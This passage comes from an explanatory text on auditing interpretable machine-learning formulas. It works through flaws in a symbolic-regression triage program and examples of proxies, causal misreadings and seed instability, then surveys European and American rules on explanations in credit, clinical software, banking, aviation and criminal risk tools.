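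The program makes a worse error with the patient's heart rate. CART gives 13 points for a rate of 140 or more, which is enough to make anyone high-risk. The program checks for this only on line 3, which it never reaches if diastolic pressure is below 50. A drop below 50 therefore stops the program from flagging a patient whose heart is racing. If the same patient had a pressure of 55, the predicted risk would be 60%.

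Since the true score is known, it is possible to look for other disagreements. All but the first of these patients breathe 18 times a minute, and all have a saturation of 98% except the second, who is the patient above:

| Age | Heart rate | Diastolic pressure | CART points | Program's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (breathing rate 22) | 80 | 75 | 8 (low) | 73% |
| 45 | 150 | 45 | 17 (high) | 11% |
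| 40 | 90 | 30 | 13 (high) | 13% |
| 70 | 80 | 45 | 13 (high) | below 0.01% |
| 69 | 60 | 45 | 8 (low) | 99.99% |

The last two rows come from line 10, which subtracts heart rate from age. Among 69- and 70-year-olds with low blood pressure, a slow pulse triggers the alarm and a fast one cancels it.

For patients who breathe fewer than 21 times a minute and have a diastolic pressure of at least 50, the program's decisions always match the score's. Most emergency department patients fall in this group, which is why the test results look so good. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of high-risk patients it catches and the share of other patients it clears, was 0.99. If the test group had 2,500 patients, as in the team's main experiments, about 225 were high-risk and the program missed at most seven of them. The misses included people with dangerously low blood pressure,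 which no one would have reason to suspect from the 0.99 alone.

A reader can find this in the program, but only by reading carefully. Aldeia and colleagues mention the oxygen term but not the missing alarms. They link the program's tests to CART's top categories, including a diastolic pressure of 35 or less, although the program never raises an alarm for a pressure that low in anyone under 69 who is breathing normally. They offered the program as an illustration, not for use on patients, so nobody was at risk. The case is still sobering because these readers had built the system.

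The program came from preliminary runs that used different settings from those behind the published averages. The team discarded programs with poor test results and took the smallest of the rest, so the chosen program's test scores are probably a little too high.

The printed code may also differ from the code that ran. The paper gives a size of 62 nodes, but the printed version has about 36 symbols if each test counts as three. Brush can attach a weight to any node, and the edited version may omit some of these weights. The reviewer needs the code that will run in the hospital and needs to know how it handles missing values. If a database stores a missing saturation as −1, line 11 gives a risk of 100%.

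### Whether readers understand a formula

The claim that these models are readable often comes from their developers. For example, Cava Lab's *Interpreting a glass-box clinical prediction model of resistant hypertension* (2023) describes FEAT's models as much easier to interpret than black boxes. An 11-node formula is surely much easier to interpret than a forest with more than 100,000 nodes, but that doesn't show that a doctor would notice when the formula is wrong.

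SRBench++, an extension of SRBench that grew out of a 2022 competition, tested systems on predicting COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. The organisers ran each system ten times and kept its model with the best test R². An infectious-disease expert then rated the statement "I trust this model" for each one, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The hybrid system uDSR came first with a nearly linear formula that contained one interaction.

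This is weak evidence about readability. The only expert was also a co-author of the study. The screen showed the system's name, the R², a simplicity score and plots of the predictions next to the formula, so a high rating may reflect a good fit more than a formula that made sense. The organisers then merged the rating with accuracy and simplicity and published only the combined scores, such as 5.75 for uDSR. Trust ratings can't exceed 5 and R² can't exceed 1, so the organisers must have converted the three parts to some other scale, and the original ratings can't be recovered from the combined scores.

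The organisers acknowledge that even an expert has to decide what counts as interpretable before comparing two models, and that this standard can shift over a long series of formulas. Asking experts to compare models directly in pairs would help, but eight models already make 28 pairs.

Trust is also the wrong thing to measure if the aim is oversight. An expert who gave the Brush program a 5 would have understood it less well than one who gave it a 2. A more useful experiment would give nurses the program and a set of patient cases, including a few like the 45-year-old above, and count how often they correctly work out the program's output and how often they object to it. The two counts could easily differ, because a nurse can follow lines 1, 2, 8 and 11 correctly without questioning line 3.

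Virgolin and colleagues called for user studies of this general kind in 2022. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, still left the assessment of readers to future work and warned that some people may find even transparent models hard to interpret. Ferguson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare*, call symbolic regression largely overlooked in medicine, and few doctors will have had practice reading its output.

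### Size as a stand-in for readability

When researchers have no reader ratings of how understandable a formula is, they count its nodes instead. The count is objective and easy to compute, and it is clearly right about very large formulas, because nobody understands one with 5,000 nodes. It is much less reliable for comparing short formulas.

SRBench++ gives the example of exp(sin(log *x*)), a nested expression with four nodes, and log *x* + sin *x* · exp *x*, which has eight. The longer one is easier to reason about because a reader can plot its parts separately and combine them, but has to work through the shorter one from the inside out.

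The same function can also appear in forms that differ greatly in clarity. One of the competition's test functions had this denominator:

$$0.2(x_1^2+x_2^2)+1$$

Operon returned a close match in this form:

$$(0.2x_1^2+1)\sqrt{\frac{0.19x_2^2}{0.2x_1^2+1}+1}\;\sqrt{\frac{0.21x_2^2}{0.2x_1^2+1}+1}$$

If the 0.19 and the 0.21 were both 0.20, the two square roots would multiply into a single term without a root, and the expressions would be identical. Because the fitted constants differ slightly, algebra software can't simplify the product, and a reader sees a complicated expression with square roots instead of the true relation, which is a sum of squares.

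Some parts of a model, which researchers call introns, have no effect on its predictions. Aldeia lists them among the things that inflate formulas. Line 7 of the Brush program is nearly an intron. The blood pressure on that line is always at least 50, so the line's value is −49 or lower and the risk is practically zero. The line could be replaced with the number −49, so a reviewer would waste time interpreting it as a medical statement that risk falls as blood pressure rises.

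Size also doesn't separate the work of applying a program from the work of checking it. A nurse applying the Brush program to one patient needs at most five tests, which is manageable at a bedside. A reviewer checking the program has to compare all eight possible endings with one another, because the flaw is in how line 3 relates to lines 8 to 11, not in any single line. The length of the longest path would be a better measure of the nurse's work, and the number of endings would be a better measure of the reviewer's.

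Virgolin and colleagues report that in clinical projects they needed several sessions with users to find out what those users needed from a model. They consider size and hand-made complexity scores simplistic, and think it more promising to learn from a particular user's answers which formulas that person finds readable. Such a measure could steer the search towards formulas that a given hospital's staff can work with. It is less suitable for a regulator, because a formula tuned to one cardiologist's preferences may confuse another, and a familiar-looking formula can still be wrong. A size limit at least applies equally to everyone, but it is best treated as a minimum requirement. It can rule out models that are probably unreadable, but the rest still have to be tested with readers.

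### How the inputs were made

A formula names its inputs but not how anyone produced them. SRBench++ has a test that shows how much this can hide. Each dataset contains five basic inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₅, plus up to five prepared columns, which are products of the basic inputs with some noise added. The best system should ignore the prepared columns and use the clean inputs. On the hardest version, the formula with the best overall score came from PySR:

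$$x_{10} + 1.53x_2x_3 + 1.23x_4^2 + x_6 + x_9$$

This formula is short and accurate. But *x*₆ is a noisy copy of 0.77*x*₁*x*₂, and *x*₉ and *x*₁₀ are noisy copies of products that contain *x*₅. Neither *x*₁ nor *x*₅ appears in the formula, although both affect the result. If *x*₁ were a patient's age, an auditor who searched the formula for "age" would find nothing and wrongly conclude that age played no role. Searching the code for an input works well when every column is a raw measurement, but it isn't enough when some columns are derived from other inputs.

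Unclear units also make a model hard to audit. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* points out that doctors and regulators may need to know where a model changes its behaviour, in which physical units, and how the cut-off compares with guidelines. A blood-sugar threshold of 7 is reasonable for diabetes in millimoles per litre, the unit used in much of Europe. In milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit, a reading of 7 would suggest a faulty meter or a life-threatening emergency. Many systems also standardise their inputs before the search. A threshold of 0.5 on a standardised heart rate means 90 beats a minute if the mean was 80 and the standard deviation 20, but a different rate in a hospital where those figures differ.

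Counts from medical records depend on how people use the health system. The strongest term in FEAT's formula for resistant high blood pressure counts visits at which a patient was on several blood-pressure drugs. A patient with the same disease who gets half their care from another provider has fewer recorded visits and so a lower score. The printed formula doesn't show this, so an auditor also needs the code that built each column, a written definition of each one, and a few real records to trace from the original entry to the final number.

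### Proxies for protected traits

A formula that uses neither race nor income can still treat people differently by race or income if another input carries the same information. Aldeia and colleagues' second example program may have such an input. It imitates a simplified early-warning score based on systolic pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, but it also uses the number of times the patient was in hospital in the past year, which partly measures illness and partly measures access to hospitals.

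Suppose two groups of equal size come to an emergency department, and 60% of one group but 20% of the other had a hospital stay in the past year. A patient with a recent stay then has a 75% chance of belonging to the first group. A program that raises urgency after a recent stay would favour that group, even if the two groups are equally ill and the difference in hospital stays comes entirely from insurance.

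A reviewer who reads a formula with five inputs can ask whether each one might cause a problem, and a doctor or social worker may well recognise the problem with hospital stays. But the formula alone can't confirm it. The reviewer also needs a table of each patient's group, the model's decision and the later outcome, to compare how often the model misses seriously ill people in each group. Many organisations don't record the group, and without it an auditor can't confirm the problem in a formula any more than in a neural network.

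Problematic combinations of inputs are harder to spot than single problematic inputs. An auditor will readily suspect postcode, but may see nothing wrong with a formula that multiplies three ordinary inputs which together identify a neighbourhood.

### Predictions mistaken for causes

A formula can include inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome. In another SRBench++ test, only the ten odd-numbered inputs out of 20 mattered. The formula with the best overall score, again from PySR, was 7.1*x*₁ + *x*₂*x*₃ + 0.27*x*₆²*x*₇. It includes two irrelevant inputs, *x*₂ and *x*₆, and leaves out seven of the ten that matter. None of the competing systems found the true formula free of irrelevant inputs.

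The more tempting mistake is to read a useful predictor as a cause. Zapata Gonzalez simulated a factory in which the size of a production batch affects both energy use and the number of workers present, but the number of workers has no effect on energy use. PySR still found a simple formula for energy use based on the number of workers and productivity, because the number of workers is a good indicator of batch size.

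On new batches from the same factory, the formula's total error was only 0.75% of total energy use. Zapata Gonzalez then asked what would happen if every batch had 300 units, and compared the answers with the simulation:

| Model | Error on new batches | Error on the what-if question |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, all inputs available | 0.75% | 42% |
| XGBoost, all inputs available | 3.4% | 11% |
| Formulas built along the true causes | 0.14% | 0.34% |

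The readable formula predicted better than XGBoost but did far worse on the question a manager would ask. Its clarity makes the error more dangerous, because a manager who reads it will naturally conclude that sending workers home saves electricity.

For the last row, Zapata Gonzalez supplied a correct diagram of what causes what and fitted a separate formula for each step. Real organisations seldom have such a diagram, and Zapata Gonzalez did not test the effect of a wrong one. On four other simulated datasets, the correct diagram helped much less. The formulas' typical error on what-if questions fell from 115% to 109%, and both errors are too large for the formulas to be useful.

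FEAT's drug count would mislead a doctor in the same way. The score rises with the number of visits at which a patient is on several blood-pressure drugs, because doctors prescribe more drugs to patients whose pressure won't come down. Taking a patient off one of the drugs would slow the rise in the count and keep the score lower, but it would probably make the patient's blood pressure worse. The formula is meant to find patients for screening and may do that well, but nothing in its printed form prevents someone from misreading it as treatment advice.

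### Different runs, different formulas

An evolutionary search starts from random formulas that depend on a number called the seed, so the same program may return a different formula from the same data if the seed changes. In Aldeia and colleagues' test on the CART score, the formulas from 25 runs of FEAT had an average size of 61 nodes and a standard deviation of 78, so some must have been several times as long as others. The runs used different seeds and different portions of the data, and both contribute to the spread. Brush's formulas varied less in size, with an average of 74 nodes and a standard deviation of 15.

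Stable size and accuracy do not guarantee a stable formula. The four hospital patients from the worked example of genetic programming illustrate this. The best formula there predicted a stay of 1.25 + 0.5*xz* days, where *x* is the number of chronic illnesses and *z* a severity score. A plain weighted sum, −1.7 + 1.7*x* + 0.85*z*, fits the same patients at least as well. Their typical errors are 0.43 and 0.27 days, a difference that would mean nothing with four patients. But the two formulas give very different accounts of new patients:

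| Chronic illnesses | Severity | Product formula | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 days | 5.1 days |
| 0 | 8 | 1.3 days | 5.1 days |
| 5 | 8 | 21.3 days | 13.6 days |

In the product formula, severity has no effect for someone without a chronic illness, while in the weighted sum each point of severity adds 0.85 days for everyone. A doctor shown only one of these formulas would form a firm and possibly false belief about how illness works.

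Larger datasets rule out more competing models, but rarely all of them. When many models still fit the data nearly equally well, they form a large Rashomon set. SRBench++ tests extrapolation because many models can fit a limited range equally well and still behave differently outside it.

When a method is unstable, the random seed can decide whether someone gets a loan. Suppose two seeds give formulas that are each correct for 90% of loan applicants. If the formulas make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 20% of applicants. If one of those applicants were refused, the letter explaining the refusal would cite a rule that the bank would not have had if it had happened to use the other seed.

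### What developers can do about it

Fixing the seed is the easiest remedy. It lets an auditor repeat the search and confirm that the developers published what the software produced, although a search that runs on several processors may still vary because the processors don't always finish in the same order. But the result is still just as arbitrary, and an auditor who sees only one seed can't tell whether the developers tried fifty and kept the formula whose inputs looked best. Auditors should therefore ask for the formulas from all the runs. If breathing rate appears in 24 of 25 formulas and oxygen saturation in three, they should be suspicious of oxygen saturation. A person should also review the applicants or patients on whom the formulas disagree.

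Developers can also publish the entire Pareto front instead of one formula from it. In the example above, the product formula has seven nodes and the weighted sum has nine, so both could be on the front, and a doctor could see that the data aren't enough to choose between them. SRBench++ recommends giving users alternatives of similar accuracy so that they can judge which one is likely to behave sensibly beyond the data. It also recommends supplying plots, derivatives and estimates of uncertainty. However, the front keeps only the most accurate formula at each size, so it leaves out another seven-node formula whose error is 1% higher, even if its meaning is entirely different.

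The main practical advantage of a readable model is that experts can edit it by hand, more precisely than anyone could repair a neural network. Two edits would remove the worst flaws in the Brush program. The first would test for a heart rate of 140 or more before looking at blood pressure, and the second would flag any diastolic pressure below 35. Each of these signs is worth 13 points under CART, so neither edit can create a false alarm. Replacing line 11 with the constant −1.94 would remove the oxygen term without changing any decision at the 50% cut-off.

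Here, though, the correct score was known in advance. When the labels are real outcomes, an expert's edit is an opinion that may be wrong, so developers have to rerun every test after an edit, on patients whose data did not inform it. If the formula has fitted weights, they also have to refit the remaining terms after deleting one, which can shift the deleted term's influence onto them. For example, if developers delete the term for hospital stays, the weight on the number of prescriptions may grow, and prescriptions may depend on access to care just as much.

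Tests at new sites catch a type of error that reading or editing a model is unlikely to reveal. Aldeia and colleagues' early-warning program flags anyone with a heart rate of at least 111. In the score it imitates, a heart rate of 115 gives only two points, and a patient needs three to be high-risk. The third point usually comes from a breathing rate of 15 to 20 breaths a minute. Most patients in the data had that point, which is apparently why the search found a heart-rate rule that doesn't check for it. A patient with a heart rate of 115 and a breathing rate of 14 has two points and is not high-risk, yet the program gives a risk above 99%. The printed rule would look just as reasonable in a hospital where more patients breathe 12 to 14 times a minute, or where nurses count more carefully, but it would produce more false alarms there.

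### What an auditor can do with a black box

An auditor can do much of this work without reading the model. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on any patient, real or invented, and change one value at a time. Lowering the blood pressure of every test patient with a very fast pulse would expose the missing alarm in a network just as it would in the Brush program. Testing 20 values of each of 77 inputs for 2,500 patients takes 3.85 million predictions, which a network as small as the seizure network can make in minutes.

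Such a search finds only what happens near the patients it starts from. If nobody in the test group has a pulse of 150 and a diastolic pressure just above 50, the flaw goes unnoticed unless the auditor thinks to invent such a patient. A verifier can look for one automatically, but only after the auditor has written down the rule that lower blood pressure must not reduce the risk in a patient with a racing heart. Someone reading the Brush program can notice the problem without having a rule in mind, because the heart-rate test is visibly on the wrong side of the blood-pressure test. It is uncertain how often reviewers would notice, since the program's own developers didn't report the problem.

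More people can also check a printed formula. A hospital can put its eleven lines on a poster, and any patient's relative with a calculator can check the result. An audit that needs patient records is limited to the few people allowed to see them, because the hospital can't publish them.

The few auditors who have the training data can check the labels, trace how each column was produced, refit the model with other seeds and compare its errors across groups. None of this is possible from the formula alone. An auditor with an opaque model and all of its data is therefore better able to detect unfair treatment of a group than one with a perfectly clear formula and no data.

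## What laws and supervisors ask of a model

How much an auditor can find out depends on the law as well as on the model. As of December 2026, the main European and American rules for credit, clinical software and aircraft require explanations, reasons, human oversight or tests, but not models that people can read. A readable model does make some of these requirements much easier to meet.

### Why a formula is not yet an explanation in Europe

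The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Article 22 allows them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

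The leading ruling on what that information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

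The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, or describing every step of the calculation, does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must give this explanation even if its model is complicated. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

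A lender therefore does not explain a refusal by printing its evolved formula on the letter. The survival formula with a logarithm inside a logarithm would clearly fail this test. The Court did not consider a short table of points, which might pass if it came with a few sentences of plain language. It also did not rule out black boxes, since a company can run any model on altered data and report what would have changed the result.

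Formulas make it easier to check whether the explanation is true. Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal came to the opposite conclusion. With a short formula and her data, an official could have found the mismatch in minutes. A company that claims a trade secret must show the formula to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see, so the official may be the only outsider to see it.

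Two other rules extend this right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, under which a score can count as the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers credit assessments that merely involve automated processing of personal data and lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review.

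### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness or triage emergency patients as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the bank or hospital to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

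Neither article specifies a type of model. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, so a developer can try to comply by using a black box with post-hoc explanations. A formula makes it easier to comply, but it isn't exempt just because it is short. Under the Act's recitals, systems that only follow rules written by people don't count as AI. That probably excludes a scorecard that experts drew up by hand, but probably not a formula that a search inferred from data.

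These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 13 and 14.

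Article 86, which is in a different chapter, gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so this right appears to apply already. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part, and a lender could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until those rules take effect. The dispute may matter little to refused borrowers, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

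### Clinical software that doctors can review

In the United States, software that supports medical decisions is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Congress exempted some software for health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

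1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a continuous heart recording.
2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians normally use, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It supports the professional's judgement and does not replace it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

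The FDA applies the last condition to software of any complexity, not only to readable models. It recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the software needs, what general method it uses, what data it was developed from and how well it performed in clinical studies. The agency lists machine learning among the acceptable methods. It adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to their own patient, which a six-term formula can show in full.

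The examples from earlier chapters would probably fare as follows. These are readings of the guidance, not FDA decisions:

| Software | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| FEAT's formula for resistant high blood pressure | Exempt | Uses ordinary records, and the doctor has time to review it |
| Random forest for the same task, well documented | Possibly exempt | Complexity alone does not disqualify it |
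| Seizure score, with findings from an EEG reader | Uncertain | Inputs are a professional's findings, but the decision concerns the next few hours |
| Neural network that reads the raw EEG | Device | Analyses a signal |
| Emergency triage program | Device | The decision is urgent |

The triage program fails the FDA's test however short it is. The FDA assumes that someone making an urgent decision lacks time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to follow it blindly. The National Law Review points out that many health care situations could count as time-critical. A nurse can follow a short triage rule faster than anything else, but the FDA does not take that into account. Once the software is a device, the FDA judges it mainly on performance, as Mangalam and Kiyono observed.

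The exemption therefore encourages the use of readable models only indirectly. Developers who qualify avoid device regulation, and a formula makes the fourth condition easier to meet. Software that reads images or raw signals fails the first condition, so its developers don't have this incentive.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Regulation B sets out the details. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that lenders must give the principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

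*Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, sets out what reasons a lender must give when it uses a scoring system to reject an applicant. The reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and the lender must include every principal one. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It must name the factor even if nobody can see how it relates to repaying a loan.

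The comments also describe two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who only just qualified or all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using complex algorithms did not release them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that they could not use an algorithm if it prevented them from doing so. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. This is the closest any of these regulators has come to preferring models that are readable by design.

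The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with a 2023 circular on the sample forms for refusal letters (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty survives because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, but lenders no longer have the agency's own statement that they may not use an unexplainable algorithm.

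According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Lenders now have less reason under this regulation to check their models for proxies of protected groups, whether or not the models are readable. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the rule in October. None of the changes Cooley lists concerns refusal letters.

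Colorado is adding its own duties from 1 January 2027. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that banks will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The state's implementing rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law applies to any type of model, but a short formula leaves customers fewer data entries to check.

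### One refused borrower and two models

Suppose a bank uses this invented formula and approves anyone with at least 60 points:

$$S = 78 - 15m - 4a + 1.5h + 2j - 0.2c - 0.01\,c\,d$$

Here *m* is the number of recent missed payments, *a* the number of recent credit applications, *h* the years of credit history and *j* the years in the current job. The other two inputs are *c*, the percentage of the card limit in use, and *d*, debt payments as a percentage of income. One applicant gets 38 points. The table compares her with people who only just qualified:

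| Term | Her data | Her points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | −15 | −6 | −9 |
| Card use × debt payments | 60 × 40 | −24 | −16 | −8 |
| Card use | 60% | −12 | −8 | −4 |
| Credit history | 6 years | +9 | +12 | −3 |
| Recent applications | 2 | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| Time in job | 5 years | +10 | +8 | +2 |

The CFPB's method compares individual factors, but the second row combines two, card use and debt payments. If the bank assigns the row's 8 points to card use, card use becomes the main reason, with a shortfall of 12. If the bank assigns them to debt payments, missed payments become the main reason. The bank can avoid the problem by naming missed payments, card balances relative to limits, debt payments relative to income and length of credit history. The formula scored all four, so a letter naming them meets the American standard.

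Evolved formulas often multiply inputs together, so the problem will be common. A formula that is just a sum of one term per input does not have it, so a lender may have reason to rule out multiplying inputs during the search.

Suppose the bank uses gradient-boosted trees and chooses the reasons with SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method. SHAP starts from a reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time in every possible order, and averages each value's effect across those orders. For a formula that adds up separate terms, averaging over a reference group gives exactly the differences that the CFPB's method uses. Boosted trees don't assign separate points to each factor, so the bank has to rely on SHAP's attributions.

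Say the trees together subtract 20 points from anyone whose card use exceeds 50% and whose debt payments exceed 35% of income, and 12 points for a missed payment. The attributions for the same woman depend on the reference applicant, who has no missed payments in either row:

| Reference applicant | Card use | Debt payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use 40%, debt payments 30% | −10 | −10 | −12 |
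| Card use 55%, debt payments 30% | 0 | −20 | −12 |

With the second reference, the letter would not mention card use, although she would regain all 20 points by reducing it to 50%. That arguably breaks the rule against leaving out a principal reason. Averaging over many reference applicants makes the result less erratic, but the bank still has to choose those applicants. Near-duplicate columns cause another error. If the trees spread a 12-point penalty for card balances evenly over three such columns, each gets only 4 points, and all three may be left off the list. The bank has to group these columns before ranking them.

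SHAP presents the same difficulty as the formula's product term, because in both cases a joint effect has to be divided between two inputs. But a reader can see the product in the formula and name both inputs, while a bank using several hundred trees may not know that the joint effect exists.

The formula and the boosted trees can still produce the same lawful letter. Regulation B does not require one method of choosing reasons, and the CFPB's comments do not exclude boosted trees. The models differ in how much work it takes to prove the letter accurate. An examiner can recalculate the formula's result by hand. For the trees, the examiner needs the model, the attribution software and the reference group, and must then judge whether the method gives results close enough to the CFPB's.

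The European test requires more from the letter. With the formula, the bank can tell the woman that she would have qualified if she had been using 23% of her card limit instead of 60%, with everything else unchanged. That would give her 60.2 points. The statement also holds for any lower percentage, since her score always rises as card use falls. The bank can search for a similar statement by running the trees repeatedly. But unless it trained them to be monotone, she might qualify at 23% but not at 15%.

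The American letter can give lawful and true reasons without telling her what would have changed the decision. Her missed payment is the largest shortfall in the table, but without it she would have only 53 points and would still be refused. SmarterArticles makes a similar complaint about post-hoc explanations in Europe, citing German researchers who found that the most popular methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

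### How bank supervisors treat complexity

In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had been their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with two other agencies. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew the 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

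The new guidance applies only to "complex" quantitative methods, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies meant to reduce the number of systems covered. A bank might argue that a six-term formula is simple arithmetic because it fits in one spreadsheet cell. The argument is weaker if the bank estimated the formula statistically from loan records, and it would be a poor reason to skip testing a formula that decides thousands of loans.

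If the formula is covered, its simplicity still helps. The agencies state that a model's inherent risk grows with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs, and they expect more rigorous testing for more complex or important models. But a short formula for a large loan portfolio would deserve thorough testing because so much money depends on it.

Banks can also validate models they cannot fully read. Where evaluating a model's theoretical construction is impractical, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that writes a credit program, but it could cover the finished program.

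The guidance does not bind banks as a law does. The agencies say they will not criticise banks for departing from it, though they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that a separate OCC framework for AI does not deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every credit refusal made with AI, but neither demand would require the model itself to be readable.

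### Aircraft software

Aircraft software certification suits formulas better than any of the rules for banks or hospitals do. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept, developers write detailed requirements, link the code to them and test it. The more harm a failure could do, the more work the standard requires. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome independently.

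Neural networks fit badly into this scheme. Their code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, so a few tests can run every line while showing almost nothing about how the network behaves. The learned weights also do not correspond to individual requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed additional "learning assurance" in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers would have to justify the training data, control the training process and show that the model works on new data. EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who use or check the system.

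A fixed formula saves engineers part of the work, because they can write it into the requirements and test the code against it, including for rounding errors and inputs that would cause division by zero. These tests show only that the aircraft computes the formula correctly. If a search found the formula in flight data, someone still has to show that the data covered the relevant conditions, which is much of what EASA asks about neural networks.

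### Courts, bail and disclosure

In criminal justice, American courts and legislatures have dealt with the secrecy of models more than their complexity. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing even though the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The court barred judges from using the score as the deciding factor and required that they receive written warnings about its limits.

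A 2019 Idaho law requires disclosure for pretrial risk tools. The public may inspect the data and documents behind a tool, defendants may review the calculation of their own score, and the developer may not claim a trade secret. A developer could comply by publishing a neural network's weights, but the right to review a calculation is far more useful to a defendant whose score comes from a three-line table.

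### The argument against requiring readable models

A law requiring readable models would have to define "readable", and the obvious definitions fail. A size limit, for example, would admit the stroke formula, which is hard to interpret because it uses sines of age, but exclude an explainable boosting machine whose curves a doctor can check one by one. Developers could also meet the limit by moving the complexity into a formula's inputs. The credit formula is short, but its inputs are the predictions of other classifiers, and a regulator who checked only the formula would approve it.

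Requiring a formula could also reduce accuracy where black boxes do better, and a creditworthy person refused a loan because of a weaker model gains little from a clearer refusal letter. Duties to give reasons or allow review avoid this problem because they leave the choice of model open, and they still apply when a better type of model appears.

A lender can meet an open-ended duty on paper with an explanation nobody has checked. Rudin's rule applies only where a readable model performs equally well, so a lender could search half-heartedly, find no good formula and keep its black box. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much searching is enough.

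Her weaker proposal, that organisations report the accuracy of the readable alternatives they tried, needs no such ruling. Bank supervisors already suggest comparing models as part of validation, so they could ask banks to include a readable model in the comparison and to supply the code and settings of the search that produced it.
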